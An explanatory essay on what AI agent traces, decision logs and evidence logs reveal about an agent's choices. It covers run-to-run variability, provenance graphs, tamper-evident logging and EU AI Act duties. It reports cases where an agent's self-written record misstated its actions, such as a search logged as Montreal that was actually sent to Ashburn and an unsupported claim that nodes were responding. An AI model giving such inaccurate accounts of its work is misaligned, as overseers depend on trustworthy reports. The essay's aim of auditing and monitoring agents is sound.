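# What an AI agent's decision and evidence logs reveal about its judgment, and what they leave out

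## What an agent run leaves on record

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as running a command, querying a database or searching a set of documents. The result of each action helps determine the next. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and investigate faults in computer systems, often with nobody watching. An engineer or auditor who later wants to know what happened reads the trace, a time-ordered record of one run's inputs, model outputs, tool calls and tool results. Even a very detailed trace may not explain why the agent took one path when another looked just as sensible. Whether it does depends largely on what kind of entries it contains and who or what wrote them.

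### The agent loop

A language model only turns text into more text. The program around it, which engineers call a harness or scaffold, turns it into an agent by running it in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, a software agent from the AI company OpenAI. The harness first assembles the model's input, called the context: general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model receives this as tokens (words or pieces of words, each encoded as a number) and produces new tokens. These form either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request, such as one to run a certain command in a certain folder. If the model produces a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the call and its output to the context, and queries the model again. The loop ends when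 the model produces a message instead of another call.

Each new context therefore begins with the whole of the previous one, and the context doubles as a running record. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write this as a formula. If C₁ is the initial context, Gₖ the model's output at step k and Rₖ the response of the environment, then the trajectory of a run with n steps is

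τ = C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ Gₙ ⊕ Rₙ

where ⊕ joins texts end to end. Vendors disagree about how to cut this sequence into units. For OpenAI a turn is the whole cycle from the user's message to the reply, which can include hundreds of tool calls; Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, counts every single pass through the loop as a turn.

A model computes a probability for each possible next token from the context. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives probability 0.6 to one command and 0.3 to another, about six runs in ten will contain the first command, and their traces will not show how likely the second one was. The same holds for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. *Thought Branches*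 (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a model defines a distribution over many possible lines of reasoning, and any one text is a single sample from it.

In practice, repeated runs of the same task differ quite a lot. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 tasks, such as scheduling and searching email, and ran each task ten times per model, for 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any difference had to come from the model. On a scale where 1 means identical, pairs of runs agreed at 0.87 in the order of the tools and at 0.69 in the arguments passed to them. When runs differed, the first difference fell within the first two steps 60% of the time. Agreement on tool order was 0.79 for requests that left several strategies open and 0.89 for structured tasks. A ticket that reports an outage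 without a cause seems to belong with the open-ended requests. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) uses a slightly different measure, the share of tasks on which repeated runs had split by the second step. That share was 18.8% across four models, but 50.5% for the Llama model among them.

An agent's runs can differ even when the model's randomness is turned all the way down. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the model favours the most probable tokens, and at temperature 0 the software should always choose the top one. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on a benchmark of 500 real software issues and still found variation at that setting. One combination of model and harness solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks across ten supposedly identical attempts. The researchers point to rounding in the arithmetic, parallel processing and the way servers batch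 requests. Many runs diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and because every output joins the context for the next one, a small early difference can grow into a different strategy. The strongest model they tested varied less than the weaker ones, but in one harness it still solved 63.5% of tasks on an average attempt and only 49.1% on all five attempts. None of these experiments used the frontier models of late 2026, which may well be more consistent.

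### Who writes which part

The entries in a trace look similar on a screen but come from different sources. The model writes each tool call, including its arguments, and the harness executes it and logs both the call and the result. An entry's label can be misleading about its source. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, the message type that carries tool results back to the model is called UserMessage, although no user wrote them.

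Lower-level software can keep its own record of the same run. *ExecWeave* (2026) contrasts agent-level logging, which records prompts, tool names, arguments and the final response, with operating-system logging, which records processes, file accesses and network connections. Operating-system logging captures activity that the harness cannot record, but a process number does not show whether that activity came from the agent, one of its helpers or an unrelated program. *ExecWeave* therefore requires that what the agent reported be kept separate from what the machine observed.

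Before it answers or acts, the model works through the problem in text called the chain of thought. Vendors differ in how much of this text reaches the log. The reasoning entry that Bolin shows consists of a short readable summary and a block of encrypted content.

Some systems also have the model fill in a form. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) propose a format called the Agent Execution Record, developed at Oracle's cloud division. The record for each step contains an intent (why the agent chose this action), an observation (what it concluded from the result) and an inference (how that conclusion changes its strategy), along with the version of the plan that prompted the step. Because the fields have a fixed structure, an operator can compare thousands of runs, which is hard to do with free text. The prompt has to ask the model for these fields,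 however, and Vispute and Kadam concede that they hold the agent's own account of its reasoning, which it may have constructed afterwards.

The record can also include summaries. When the context in Codex grows past a set limit, the harness replaces the conversation so far with a shorter list of items, and the model continues from that list. The summary is then both a record of the earlier steps and an input to the later ones. A second agent can also write an account of a run. In *Watson*, Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues (2024) use a surrogate agent that runs on the same language model as the original, with the same settings. They give it the original's input and output and have it supply reasoning that could lead from one to the other. To test that reasoning, they mask parts of the original prompt one at a time and measure how much the probabilities of the agent's output shift. They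 discard reasoning that focuses on parts with little influence. The reasoning that remains is a careful reconstruction, but it comes from a separate run, not the one that produced the decision.

Records at any of these layers can also be divided by content into an evidence log and a decision log. The evidence log lists what information the agent obtained, from where and when. The decision log lists what the agent chose or concluded, often with a reason and a confidence. A verdict is the conclusion that the agent reports at the end of a run or step. The harness can compile most of an evidence log without help from the model, whereas the reasons and conclusions in a decision log are largely the model's own words. The evidence on file is not necessarily what led to the decision. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that what influenced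 an outcome can differ from what supports it. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it.

### What a tracing product stores

OpenAI's *Tracing* documents what one commercial tool for agent developers records. A trace covers one turn and consists of spans, one for each recorded step. An agent span contains the agent's name, model, instructions, token counts, duration and status. A generation span contains the input and output of one model response. A tool span contains the tool's name, the arguments and the result, with error details if the call failed.

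The documentation includes a real turn in which a main agent hands parts of its work to two sub-agents. The turn lasted 1 minute and 37 seconds and produced 3 agent spans, 11 generation spans and 10 tool spans, including one for a call that took 87 milliseconds. The agents used 252,468 tokens, of which 2,699 (about 1%) were output. The rest were input, much of it presumably the same context resent at each generation.

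A developer can work out from such a trace which sub-agent fetched a document, how long it took and what came back. The trace has no field for the model's reasons. If the model gave any, they appear as free text somewhere in the output of a generation. Rombaut and colleagues regard this as a general limit of operational monitoring, which shows where and when a failure occurred but gives little insight into why the agent responded as it did. The Agent Execution Record is an attempt to fill that gap, and the incident Vispute and Kadam use to illustrate it is a good test of how much a fuller record helps.

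### A database outage

In one incident, an agent that diagnoses faults receives a ticket about failed connections to a database cluster, a group of machines (nodes) that serve one database. It investigates without human help, changes its plan along the way and reports that one node ran out of memory.

The table is a shortened adaptation of the original run. In the original, the letters "TNS" appear in a tool result, and the agent first rules out a fault in the domain name system, which translates names into network addresses. The adaptation puts the letters in the ticket, starts with the original's second check and merges the last steps into one. TNS is a prefix that Oracle's database software gives to errors in its connection layer. The listener is the process on a database server that accepts incoming connections. If it is not running, new clients cannot connect, even if the database itself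 is working.

| Entry | Content | Author | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | Applications cannot connect to the database. The client error contains "TNS". | Ticket system | Evidence |
| Plan 1 | Find the component that blocks connections. Begin with the listener. | Model | Decision |
| Step 1, intent | Establish whether the listener is running on each node. | Model | Decision |
| Step 1, tool call | Get listener status for nodes 1, 2 and 3. | Model; the harness records it | Decision |
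| Step 1, result | Node 1: OK. Node 2: OK. Node 3: TNS-12541, no listener. | Tool; the harness records it | Evidence |
| Step 1, conclusion | The listener on node 3 is down, which explains the failed connections. | Model | Decision |
| Plan 2 | Stop the general search. Find out why node 3 lost its listener. | Model | Decision |
| Step 2, tool call | Read the system log of node 3. | Model; the harness records it | Decision |
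| Step 2, result | Node 3 ran out of memory, and the operating system killed the listener. | Tool; the harness records it | Evidence |
| Verdict | Out-of-memory kill on node 3. Confidence: 0.95. | Model | Decision |

Most engineers would close the ticket based on this record. The agent changes its plan when the evidence gives it reason to, names a specific fault in its verdict, and states its confidence, which is the probability it assigns to that conclusion. Suppose also that every entry is accurate, which would take some checking.

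### The judgment behind the entries

The underlying judgment still has to be found. It includes both the computation that produced a choice and what the model would have chosen if the inputs had been different. The computation consists of the numbers the network calculates from its fixed weights and the current context to get its probabilities for the next token. What the model would have chosen depends on how those probabilities change with the context. For example, an experimenter can delete "TNS" from the ticket, or add a mention of a firewall change that morning, and run the model again to see how often the agent still begins with the listener. She can do this only if she still has the same model and the exact context.

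The definition needs both parts. A full printout of the computation would list billions of arithmetic operations, and no reader could tell from it which features of the ticket mattered. Rerunning the agent with altered tickets can show that a feature mattered, but not how.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) describes what a record of this kind might look like in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. He proposes "thought logging", in which a system would take the computational facts about an AI system and produce a running list of its goals, judgments and probabilities. His toy example, for a chess program, lists the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the move. These entries look much like those in a decision log, but a separate system would derive them from the program's internals, whereas a decision log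 is the model's report on itself. Chalmers also proposes "reason logging", which would link an earlier state to a later one wherever the earlier state played a substantial role in forming the later one. The outage table lacks roughly this kind of link. No one has a general way to supply such links yet, and Chalmers calls thought logging a long-term project for which he sees no broad and reliable techniques so far.

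The definition of "judgment" used here does not assume that the agent is conscious. An agent's preference for one check over another is a pattern in what it computes and does. Chalmers is similarly careful with his own terms. A thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal, and one can accept that without deciding whether thermostats have minds. Chalmers treats logging conscious states as a separate project.

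In the outage, that preference showed at the first step. "TNS" in the ticket could have meant a dead listener or a broken network path between the applications and the database, which a simple connection test would have checked for. Plan 1 starts with the listener, and the intent gives the purpose of the check, but neither entry records why the agent chose to start there rather than with the network.

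## What logs can establish

If the outage trace is sound, meaning that nothing in it is missing or wrong, an engineer can tell what the agent had seen at each step, because the context holds everything specific to this run that the model could draw on. When the agent asked for the listener status, it had its instructions, the ticket and its own plan, but nothing yet from any of the three nodes. In the original run it also had three retrieved passages, apparently two from runbooks (a team's written procedures) and one from a past incident. The Agent Execution Record of Vispute and Kadam stores the identifiers of those passages and their total length, 2,840 tokens. A reader therefore knows which documents entered the context, and these are far fewer than the documents the agent could have searched.

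She can also say what the agent did. It requested the status of all three nodes, then read only node 3's system log. It never ran a connection test between the applications and the database. That last finding depends on the trace being complete, since one missing entry could overturn it.

The order of the entries rules out some explanations. A fact that an agent retrieves at step 6 cannot be its reason for what it did at step 3. In the outage, the report of the memory shortage arrived at step 2, too late to be the reason the agent checked the listener. The model could still have suspected a memory problem from the start, because of its training or the past incident it had retrieved. Even so, ruling out one explanation can decide a serious dispute. If a customer accuses an agent of trading on a confidential document, and the document entered the context only after the trade, the accusation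 fails, at least for that run.

### Links between entries

The order of entries in a log doesn't show which earlier entries mattered to a later one. Wang and colleagues approach this problem by turning the trace into a graph, which they call execution provenance. Some nodes are evidence units, such as a ticket, a tool result or a conclusion, whose content a reader can compare with other content. The others are execution units, which are events with an actor and a duration, such as a tool call. A typical log puts a call and its result into one entry, while the graph makes them two linked nodes. The survey defines nine types of link.

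| Link | Meaning | Example from the outage | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | A step took in an item | The listener results were in the context when the model wrote Plan 2 | Read the log |
| Generate | A step produced an item | The status call returned "no listener" for node 3 | Read the log |
| Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | Plan 2 replaced Plan 1 | Read the log if it keeps versions; otherwise match the items |
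| Derive | One item's content is a copy, summary or other reworking of another's | The verdict restates the system log | Compare the contents, or rely on the agent's own citation |
| Support | One item's content gives good grounds for a claim or step | The system log supports the verdict | Judge the two contents |
| Contradict | Two contents cannot both be true | A status of "OK" for node 3 at the same moment would contradict the step 1 conclusion | Judge the two contents |
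| Invalidate | A later item of at least equal authority makes an earlier one unusable | A later check that finds the listener running would invalidate "the listener is down" | Judge the contents, their authority and their timing |
| Trigger | Something caused a step to happen at all | The result for node 3 prompted the agent to read a system log | Rerun without it, unless the harness started the step automatically |
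| Depend-on | Something shaped how a step went | The result named node 3, so the agent asked for that node's log | Rerun with it removed or changed |

These links follow different rules about time. If step s depends on item d, then s must come later than d, which generalizes the rule about steps 3 and 6. Support has no such rule, because it relates two contents whether or not the agent ever read them. The system log of node 3, which the agent read only at step 2, supports its conclusion at step 1 that the listener was down. The log therefore helps show that the conclusion was right, but the agent didn't use it to reach that conclusion.

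Wang and colleagues also label each link by whether the harness emitted it, a person or model inferred it afterwards, or the agent declared it. Vispute and Kadam's format contains several declared links. The verdict in the original database run lists steps 2, 3 and 4 as its evidence chain, and the second plan names step 2 as the trigger for the revision. An investigator can use these as leads, but the survey ranks declared links as the weakest kind because a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on one it never mentions.

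A Depend-on link is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. A log records only what happened, so logging single tokens instead of steps cannot establish such a link. The survey therefore recommends logging at the level of steps and using the rest of the budget to make runs replayable and to set a fixed procedure for judging support. The argument follows directly from the definitions and seems right.

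Even with replays, a run may not have one correct graph. Annotators can disagree over whether an observation triggered a step or the plan that anticipated it did. In the outage, an annotator could defend either the listener result or Plan 2 as the trigger for reading the system log. The survey's catalogue of 25 entries includes no benchmark that tests the whole chain from evidence to final action. The catalogue was compiled by following citations from fifteen starting works, without an independent second coder, so it may omit such a benchmark.

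### What the next action implies

An auditor rarely has time to draw such a graph by hand. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues at Sapienza University of Rome offer a narrower, automated method in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026). It converts a trace into a structured report on each step, and then into a short explanation for people who are not engineers. The method compares what the agent seems to treat as settled with the evidence for it in the trace. It does not assess whether the agent's final answer is correct.

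The software first converts the trace into a standard sequence of actions and observations. A language model then breaks the user's goal down into requirements, each small enough to check separately. For every requirement r and step t, the model proposes a behavioural commitment, written β, which is either "open" or "satisfied". It infers this from the agent's next relevant action:

βₜ(r) = f(aₜ₊₁, r)

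Here aₜ₊₁ is the action after step t, and f determines whether that action indicates that the agent treats r as resolved. The model also looks for internal evidence, which is text the agent produced, such as its reflections or tool inputs, and external evidence, which is what the environment returned, such as tool results and error messages. Every "satisfied" must cite a particular entry in the trace. Ordinary code discards citations to the wrong kind of entry, and an optional further check tests whether the cited text entails the requirement. The three yes-or-no values give eight combinations, and fixed rules assign each a label.

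| Agent acts as if settled | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded | No |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap | No |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence | Yes |
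| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition | Yes |

Suppose one requirement in the outage example is to establish that the applications can reach the database machines over the network. After step 1, the agent's next action is to read the system log of node 3. The language model could reasonably infer that the agent considers the network requirement met, in which case β is "satisfied" and its pointer is the log request. The agent wrote nothing about the network, so there is no internal evidence. The listener status describes a process on each node and doesn't test the path from the applications, so there is no external evidence either. The label is therefore "ungrounded". An engineer who reads it can tell that the agent moved on as though the network were fine, and that nothing in the trace supports that.

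The label describes only behaviour, because the framework infers the agent's commitment from its next action and never examines the model's internals. An agent that had not thought of the network would have read the log next, but so might one that had considered a network fault and judged it unlikely. On a stricter reading, looking at a log might not commit the agent to any view about the network. The label would then be "genuine gap", which does not count as a mismatch.

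Vineis and colleagues tested the framework on 548 traces of agents answering questions. Three agents answered the same 116 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and two of them also answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several sources. A human annotator wrote the reports for 32 of the traces, covering 12 questions. The researchers scored each automatic report by the share of the annotator's requirements, counted at every step, that it reproduced with no error in commitment, evidence or label. The framework, using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, averaged 0.816. The same model averaged 0.061 when asked to fill in the whole report at once, and 74% of those reports scored zero.

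The gap is partly due to the strict scoring, in which one wrong pointer loses a requirement. But both methods received the same traces, requirements and categories, so the staged procedure with its checks evidently helps a lot. The framework did worst, at 0.644, on eight traces from an outside collection that consist mostly of the agent's reasoning and show no explicit calls to external tools. It scored 0.904 and 0.842 on the other two agents. These results come from small samples of question-answering tasks, and the score measures how well the software's reading of a trace matches a person's. Even a perfect score would not show that the agent was committed to anything in the sense the label suggests.

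The evaluation also found problems with asking a language model to summarise a trace directly. People rated 97% of the explanations based on the framework's reports positively overall, but only 31% of those the model wrote straight from the trace. Of the 23 direct explanations that both people and a second language model rated, people approved 22% and the second model approved 83%. When given the framework's report for comparison, the second model caught 14 of the 16 explanations that people had found unfaithful to the trace, but it also rejected about 20 that they had accepted.

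### Checking a self-written record

Vineis and colleagues take the trace as given, which is risky if the agent wrote it. An Agent Execution Record has five files, which cover the trigger and the authority under which the agent acts, the successive plans, the steps, the verdict, and data about the run such as its cost. Vispute and Kadam have the agent record its reasons during the run because, they argue, nobody can faithfully recover them later from saved state. Other software can observe the agent's tool calls directly, however, so it can check the agent's account of them.

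The logging design records the run at three points. A wrapper around each tool server logs every request and response exchanged through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A hook in the command shell logs each command with its arguments before it runs. A background process monitors the agent's working folders and logs every file that appears, changes or disappears. The agent can read these logs but cannot change them.

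After the run, a script compares the agent's record with the captures. A call that appears only in the record may be fabricated, and one that appears only in the captures is a hidden call. The script also compares tool names and inputs. In Vispute and Kadam's own deployment, an agent reported a search in the Montreal region, but the request it sent specified Ashburn. An investigator with only the agent's record would have believed the search was in Montreal. With the captured request, she can find the error without knowing anything about the agent's reasoning.

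The script gives a fidelity score from 0 to 1 for how well the agent's account of its actions agrees with the captured actions. Vispute and Kadam list five components of the score: coverage of tool-server calls, coverage of shell commands, the rate of matching tool names, the fabrication rate and the hidden-call rate. They don't list matching inputs, the check that exposes the Montreal error. If the list is exhaustive, a run with that error could still score perfectly, so an auditor should read the individual mismatches as well as the score.

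The captures can also test stated intentions to a limited extent. If the agent gives "rule out DNS" as its intent, the tool log shows whether it ran a name lookup, though it may have done so for another reason. The captures can miss details, since a script that the agent writes and runs may appear in the shell log as a single command, whatever it does. Vispute and Kadam have published the design and a plan for evaluating it, but no measured scores yet.

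### Unaltered, complete, true

An auditor who did not observe the run needs to know that nobody has altered the log, that it is complete, and that its contents are true. A log can easily have one of these properties without the others.

The usual protection against alteration is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from some content, and even a small change in the content gives a different fingerprint. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source package by Brian Kuan that builds such a chain inside an agent. Each action becomes one line in a file, and each line carries the hash of the line before it:

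Lᵢ = (eᵢ, H(Lᵢ₋₁))

where eᵢ is the new entry, Lᵢ₋₁ the previous line and H the hash function. If someone edits an old line, its hash no longer matches the one in the next line, and anyone with the file can run the check.

The agent's operator can delete or rewrite log entries and recompute the hashes from that point on, and the file will again be consistent. If a witness outside the operator's control regularly stores the number of entries and the latest hash, the operator can't change or remove anything older than the witness's last reading without being caught. Neither the hashes nor the witness can reveal an action that was never logged.

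Such protection is still rare. Wang and colleagues found no mention of tamper-evidence, signing or attestation in descriptions of the observability and provenance systems they reviewed. Whoever runs the agent can usually edit its log, which is acceptable for debugging but not for an outside audit.

Independent captures help with completeness, but only for the channels they cover. Many logs will also be incomplete by design. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents check new clients. Keeping every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive, and several companies hold the data and do not share it. Srikumar and Nguyen advise firms to log selectively and to monitor high-stakes agents more closely. This is sensible for catching failures, but an investigator may later need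 a step that nobody kept. Kuan told Help Net Security that the agent behind July's intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, took roughly 17,600 actions in five days, and that the company could retrieve only some of the agent's logs.

It is harder to establish that a logged claim is true, as the original database record shows. According to the verdict, the agent rejected a network partition (a break in the connection between machines) because all nodes were reachable, with step 1 cited as the evidence. At step 1 the agent had looked up the database's name and received three addresses. A name lookup does not contact the machines at those addresses, so it cannot show that they are reachable, but the agent wrote in its observation that all three were "responding". A hash chain would preserve this claim, and the interceptors would confirm that the lookup took place. In the scheme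 of Vineis and colleagues, the agent's own statement would probably count as internal evidence and be labelled "self grounded", which is not a mismatch. To catch the error, someone has to compare the claim with the tool result and know what a name lookup does.

### What EU law asks for

The European Union's AI Act contains a duty to keep logs and a right to an explanation. *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition against a database. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

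*Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system. They can demand one from the organisation that used the system if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

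An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cobalt, postponed several of the Act's deadlines. The logging duty now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I. The Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026, as another law firm, SRD Rechtsanwälte, points out. The right to an explanation presumably applies from that date, even though the right concerns Annex III systems, whose logging duty starts more than a year later.

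Neither article expressly requires a reason for choosing one option over another. A court might decide that a meaningful explanation of a refused loan has to include the reason the bank did not approve it, but the text refers only to the main elements of the decision taken. The logging duty covers events, so a provider could record that an agent queried the listener, and when, without recording that it could also have run a network test.

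## Why a complete record does not settle the choice

An engineer who reads that the agent queried the listener rarely wonders why anyone would do that when clients cannot connect. She wonders why the agent did it rather than test the network, which looked just as sensible. Even a flawless trace may leave her without an answer. The argument for this has four premises:

1. To ask why an agent did something is usually to ask why it did that rather than something else.
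2. The evidence for one option may support another option equally well.
3. An agent can have a good reason for an action and still take the action for a different reason.
4. Agents that follow different decision rules can leave identical traces.

When all four conditions hold, the trace fits several explanations of the choice and gives no reason to prefer one. The conditions do not hold for every choice, even in a short run like the outage.

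### This rather than that

Fires need oxygen as well as sparks, but people normally explain a fire by the spark alone. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton argues that whether a cause explains an event depends on the comparison the questioner has in mind. A farmer in India may blame a famine on the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government for not storing enough food. Both can be right, because the farmer is comparing this year with other years and the official is comparing India with other countries that had a drought. Lipton calls the thing that did not happen the foil, and a cause can explain an event relative to one foil but not another.

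Lipton argues that to explain why E happened rather than F, one generally has to cite a cause of E that has no counterpart in the case of F. His main example comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. Under Lewis's own account, the explanation must be a cause of E that would not have been a cause of F, and the invitation from Monash passes that test. But if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass, because it would still have been a cause of his going to Monash and would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. Yet it obviously wouldn't explain the choice. Lipton's condition excludes it, because the Oxford invitation would be its counterpart.

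In the outage, the letters "TNS" in the ticket fit a dead listener as well as a broken network path. They may well explain why the agent began with connections rather than, say, a full disk, but not why it began with the listener rather than the network. The trace is much more useful for a different comparison. If the engineer asks why the agent then read the log of node 3 rather than node 1, she can see in the tool result that node 3 had no listener and node 1 did.

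The question "why did it query the listener?" is too vague to answer unless the engineer names the foil, the action she is comparing it with. The agent could have done many other things, and a different change in its situation would have led to each. Once she specifies the network test, she can set aside the reasons that favour both checks and look only at what might favour one over the other.

Lipton acknowledges gaps in this account. It works best for comparing two cases that both occurred, as with two countries. The agent never ran the network test, so the engineer has to ask what would have been different if it had. The account also does not settle what to say when several differences operate at once, which is probably normal for an agent with a ticket, a plan and three retrieved passages in its context.

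*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) restates his condition in terms of structural causal models, sets of equations specifying how each variable depends on others. It also distinguishes "Why P rather than Q?", which compares what happened with something hypothetical, from "Why P but Q?", which compares two things that both happened. An engineer asks a "P but Q" question when she asks why an agent checked the listener on Monday but the network on Tuesday. If the model, the ticket and the context were the same on both days, the whole answer is that the random draw of tokens or the arithmetic on the servers differed. She learns that nothing in the ticket made the difference, but she still doesn't know what makes the agent inclined to check the listener at all.

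### Evidence for both options

Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable when the first is true than when the second is. If "TNS" appears as often when the network path is broken as when the listener is dead, it is good evidence of a connection fault but does not show which of the two it is.

The choice between checks also depends on how long each one takes and what its result could rule out. In the original run that Vispute and Kadam describe, the name lookup took 120 milliseconds and the listener query took 340, so speed hardly mattered in choosing between them. The listener query returned a separate answer for each node, which might have made it more attractive than a single connection test, but the agent may have given that no weight. A trace contains the facts the agent had, but not how much weight it gave each one.

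This is easy to overlook because the first check found the fault, which makes the choice look obviously right in retrospect. But the result came after the choice and cannot have influenced it. If a firewall had been to blame, the same choice on the same evidence would look like an unnecessary step.

An Oracle database expert might reply that the evidence was never balanced, because in her experience most errors with this prefix come from the listener. That would be a good reason to start with the listener, and the network side has no comparable one, but it would not show that the agent started there for that reason.

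### Having a reason and acting on it

The philosopher Donald Davidson's 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), centres on this distinction. Davidson points out that a consideration can count in favour of what someone does without being what moved that person to do it. Someone who takes the stairs may want both to exercise and to avoid a colleague in the lift. Either reason would justify taking the stairs, but if she took them only to avoid the colleague, she didn't act on her wish to exercise.

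Many philosophers at the time denied that reasons could be causes. They argued that causal claims depend on general laws and on induction, whereas people usually know why someone acted without either. Davidson accepted that an explanation by reasons does not essentially involve laws, but held that it can still pick out a cause. His main argument, as *Davidson’s “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”* reconstructs it, is that there is no real alternative to treating the reason someone acted on as a cause. The wish to avoid the colleague and the wish for exercise both justify taking the stairs, so justification cannot single out the wish she acted on. The difference is clear if only the wish to avoid the colleague caused her to take the stairs.

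*Reasons, actions, and the will* credits Davidson with making the causal view dominant again. That view still has critics, and *Reasons for Action* (2011) proposes a different account of how an agent's own reasons explain an action. The argument about logs does not depend on who is right, because it uses only the distinction and not Davidson's explanation of it.

In a later essay on weakness of will, he argues that the reason with the greatest causal strength need not be the one the person considers best. A smoker, for example, may light a cigarette against her own better judgement. An honest list of an agent's grounds, ranked by merit, could therefore differ from a list of what influenced it most.

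This applies to an AI agent even if it has no wishes or beliefs in the human sense. Its context contains considerations that favour a step, and each one either affected the choice of that step or did not. An operative reason is a consideration that did affect the choice, whether or not the agent stated it. Suppose one of the runbook passages in the context advises checking the listener first, and the ticket contains "TNS". Both favour the listener query. The trace shows that both were in the context when the model chose, but it could look the same if the runbook passage had made no difference. To find out whether the passage mattered, the engineer would have to remove it and rerun the decision.

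### Two rules, one trace

The same problem arises for an agent's whole decision procedure. Consider two rules, invented along with their probabilities for this example. Under rule X, the agent works through the layers of the infrastructure from the top, whatever the error message. Under rule Y, it looks for familiar strings in the ticket and reacts to "TNS". Under either rule, the probability that the agent's first check on this ticket is the listener query is 0.70. Suppose everything else in the trace is also equally probable under both rules.

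Bayes' theorem then gives the odds between the rules once the engineer has read the trace:

P(X | trace) / P(Y | trace) = [P(X) / P(Y)] × [P(trace | X) / P(trace | Y)]

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the trace favours X over Y. Here it is 0.70 / 0.70 = 1. If the engineer thought X three times as likely as Y before seeing the trace, perhaps because the agent was instructed to be systematic, she should still think so afterwards. Logging every token and timing each call to the microsecond would change the odds only if some detail were more probable under one rule than under the other.

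Real traces sometimes contain such details. The first plan in Vispute and Kadam's original run lists checks of name resolution, listeners, network and recent changes, in that order. That looks more like an agent working through layers than one reacting to a string. If agents under rule X wrote such a plan in 60% of runs and agents under rule Y in 30% (again, invented figures), seeing the plan would double the odds in favour of X. A ratio of exactly 1 is therefore an extreme case. How far a written plan or reason should shift the odds depends on how often an agent writes it when something else drives the choice, and only experiments can measure that.

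### Exact replay

An engineer who has the model's weights, the exact context and the random seed (the number that fixes the software's random draws) can rerun the decision and get the same listener query, if the servers also repeat their arithmetic exactly, which is not guaranteed. She might therefore object that she lacks nothing.

Lipton answers this well with the example of a car that belches black smoke. Its owner asks why, and God gives him a complete deduction of the smoke from the laws of nature and the state of the engine. The deduction may not help much, because many causes of the smoke are also causes of the car's normal operation, and removing one of those may stop the engine. The owner needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally. An exact replay has the same shortcoming. We can deduce from the weights, the context and the seed that the agent queries the listener,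 but that deduction doesn't show which of the many tokens in the context would have to change for the agent to test the network instead.

The objection is right that the information that would settle the matter exists, since the weights must implement rule X, rule Y, some mixture of them or some other procedure. But replaying this one ticket cannot extract that information, because X and Y agree on it. Replay does let the engineer read the probabilities that the model assigned to other tokens, which gives her an idea of how close the model came to choosing the network test. It also gives her a fixed starting point from which to change one input at a time.

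### Many runs

A single run may be too little data. A pattern will emerge across thousands of traces, provided they come from situations in which the rules disagree. Suppose that on tickets without the string "TNS", rule X still leads to the listener with probability 0.70, but rule Y does so with probability only 0.20.

| Observation | Probability under X | Probability under Y | Likelihood ratio |
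|---|---|---|---|
| One run on the original ticket; the agent queries the listener | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 100 runs on the original ticket, whatever the mix of first checks | Same as under Y | Same as under X | 1 |
| One run on a ticket without "TNS"; the agent queries the listener | 0.70 | 0.20 | 3.5 |
| Five runs on tickets without "TNS"; the agent queries the listener every time | 0.168 | 0.00032 | 525 |

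A hundred repetitions of the same ticket add nothing that helps settle the choice, while five tickets of a different kind nearly settle it. An operator whose tickets are all alike can therefore collect logs for years without getting any closer to an answer.

From varied tickets she learns about the agent's policy, meaning how it tends to choose across situations, but she may not learn which rule it followed in a particular run. Suppose an agent follows rule X in 80% of its runs and rule Y in the other 20%. Since both rules lead to the listener equally often on the original ticket, the chance that X produced the query in this run stays at 80%. A team deciding whether to deploy the agent can accept that uncertainty because it mostly needs to know the policy, but a customer who disputes one decision may not be satisfied with an average.

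### Reasons recorded during the run

Vispute and Kadam offer their Agent Execution Record as a remedy for a closely related problem, which they call non-identifiability. In statistics, a quantity is non-identifiable if different values of it would produce the same data. They define the saved state at step k as

Sₖ = (Mₖ, Cₖ, Tₖ)

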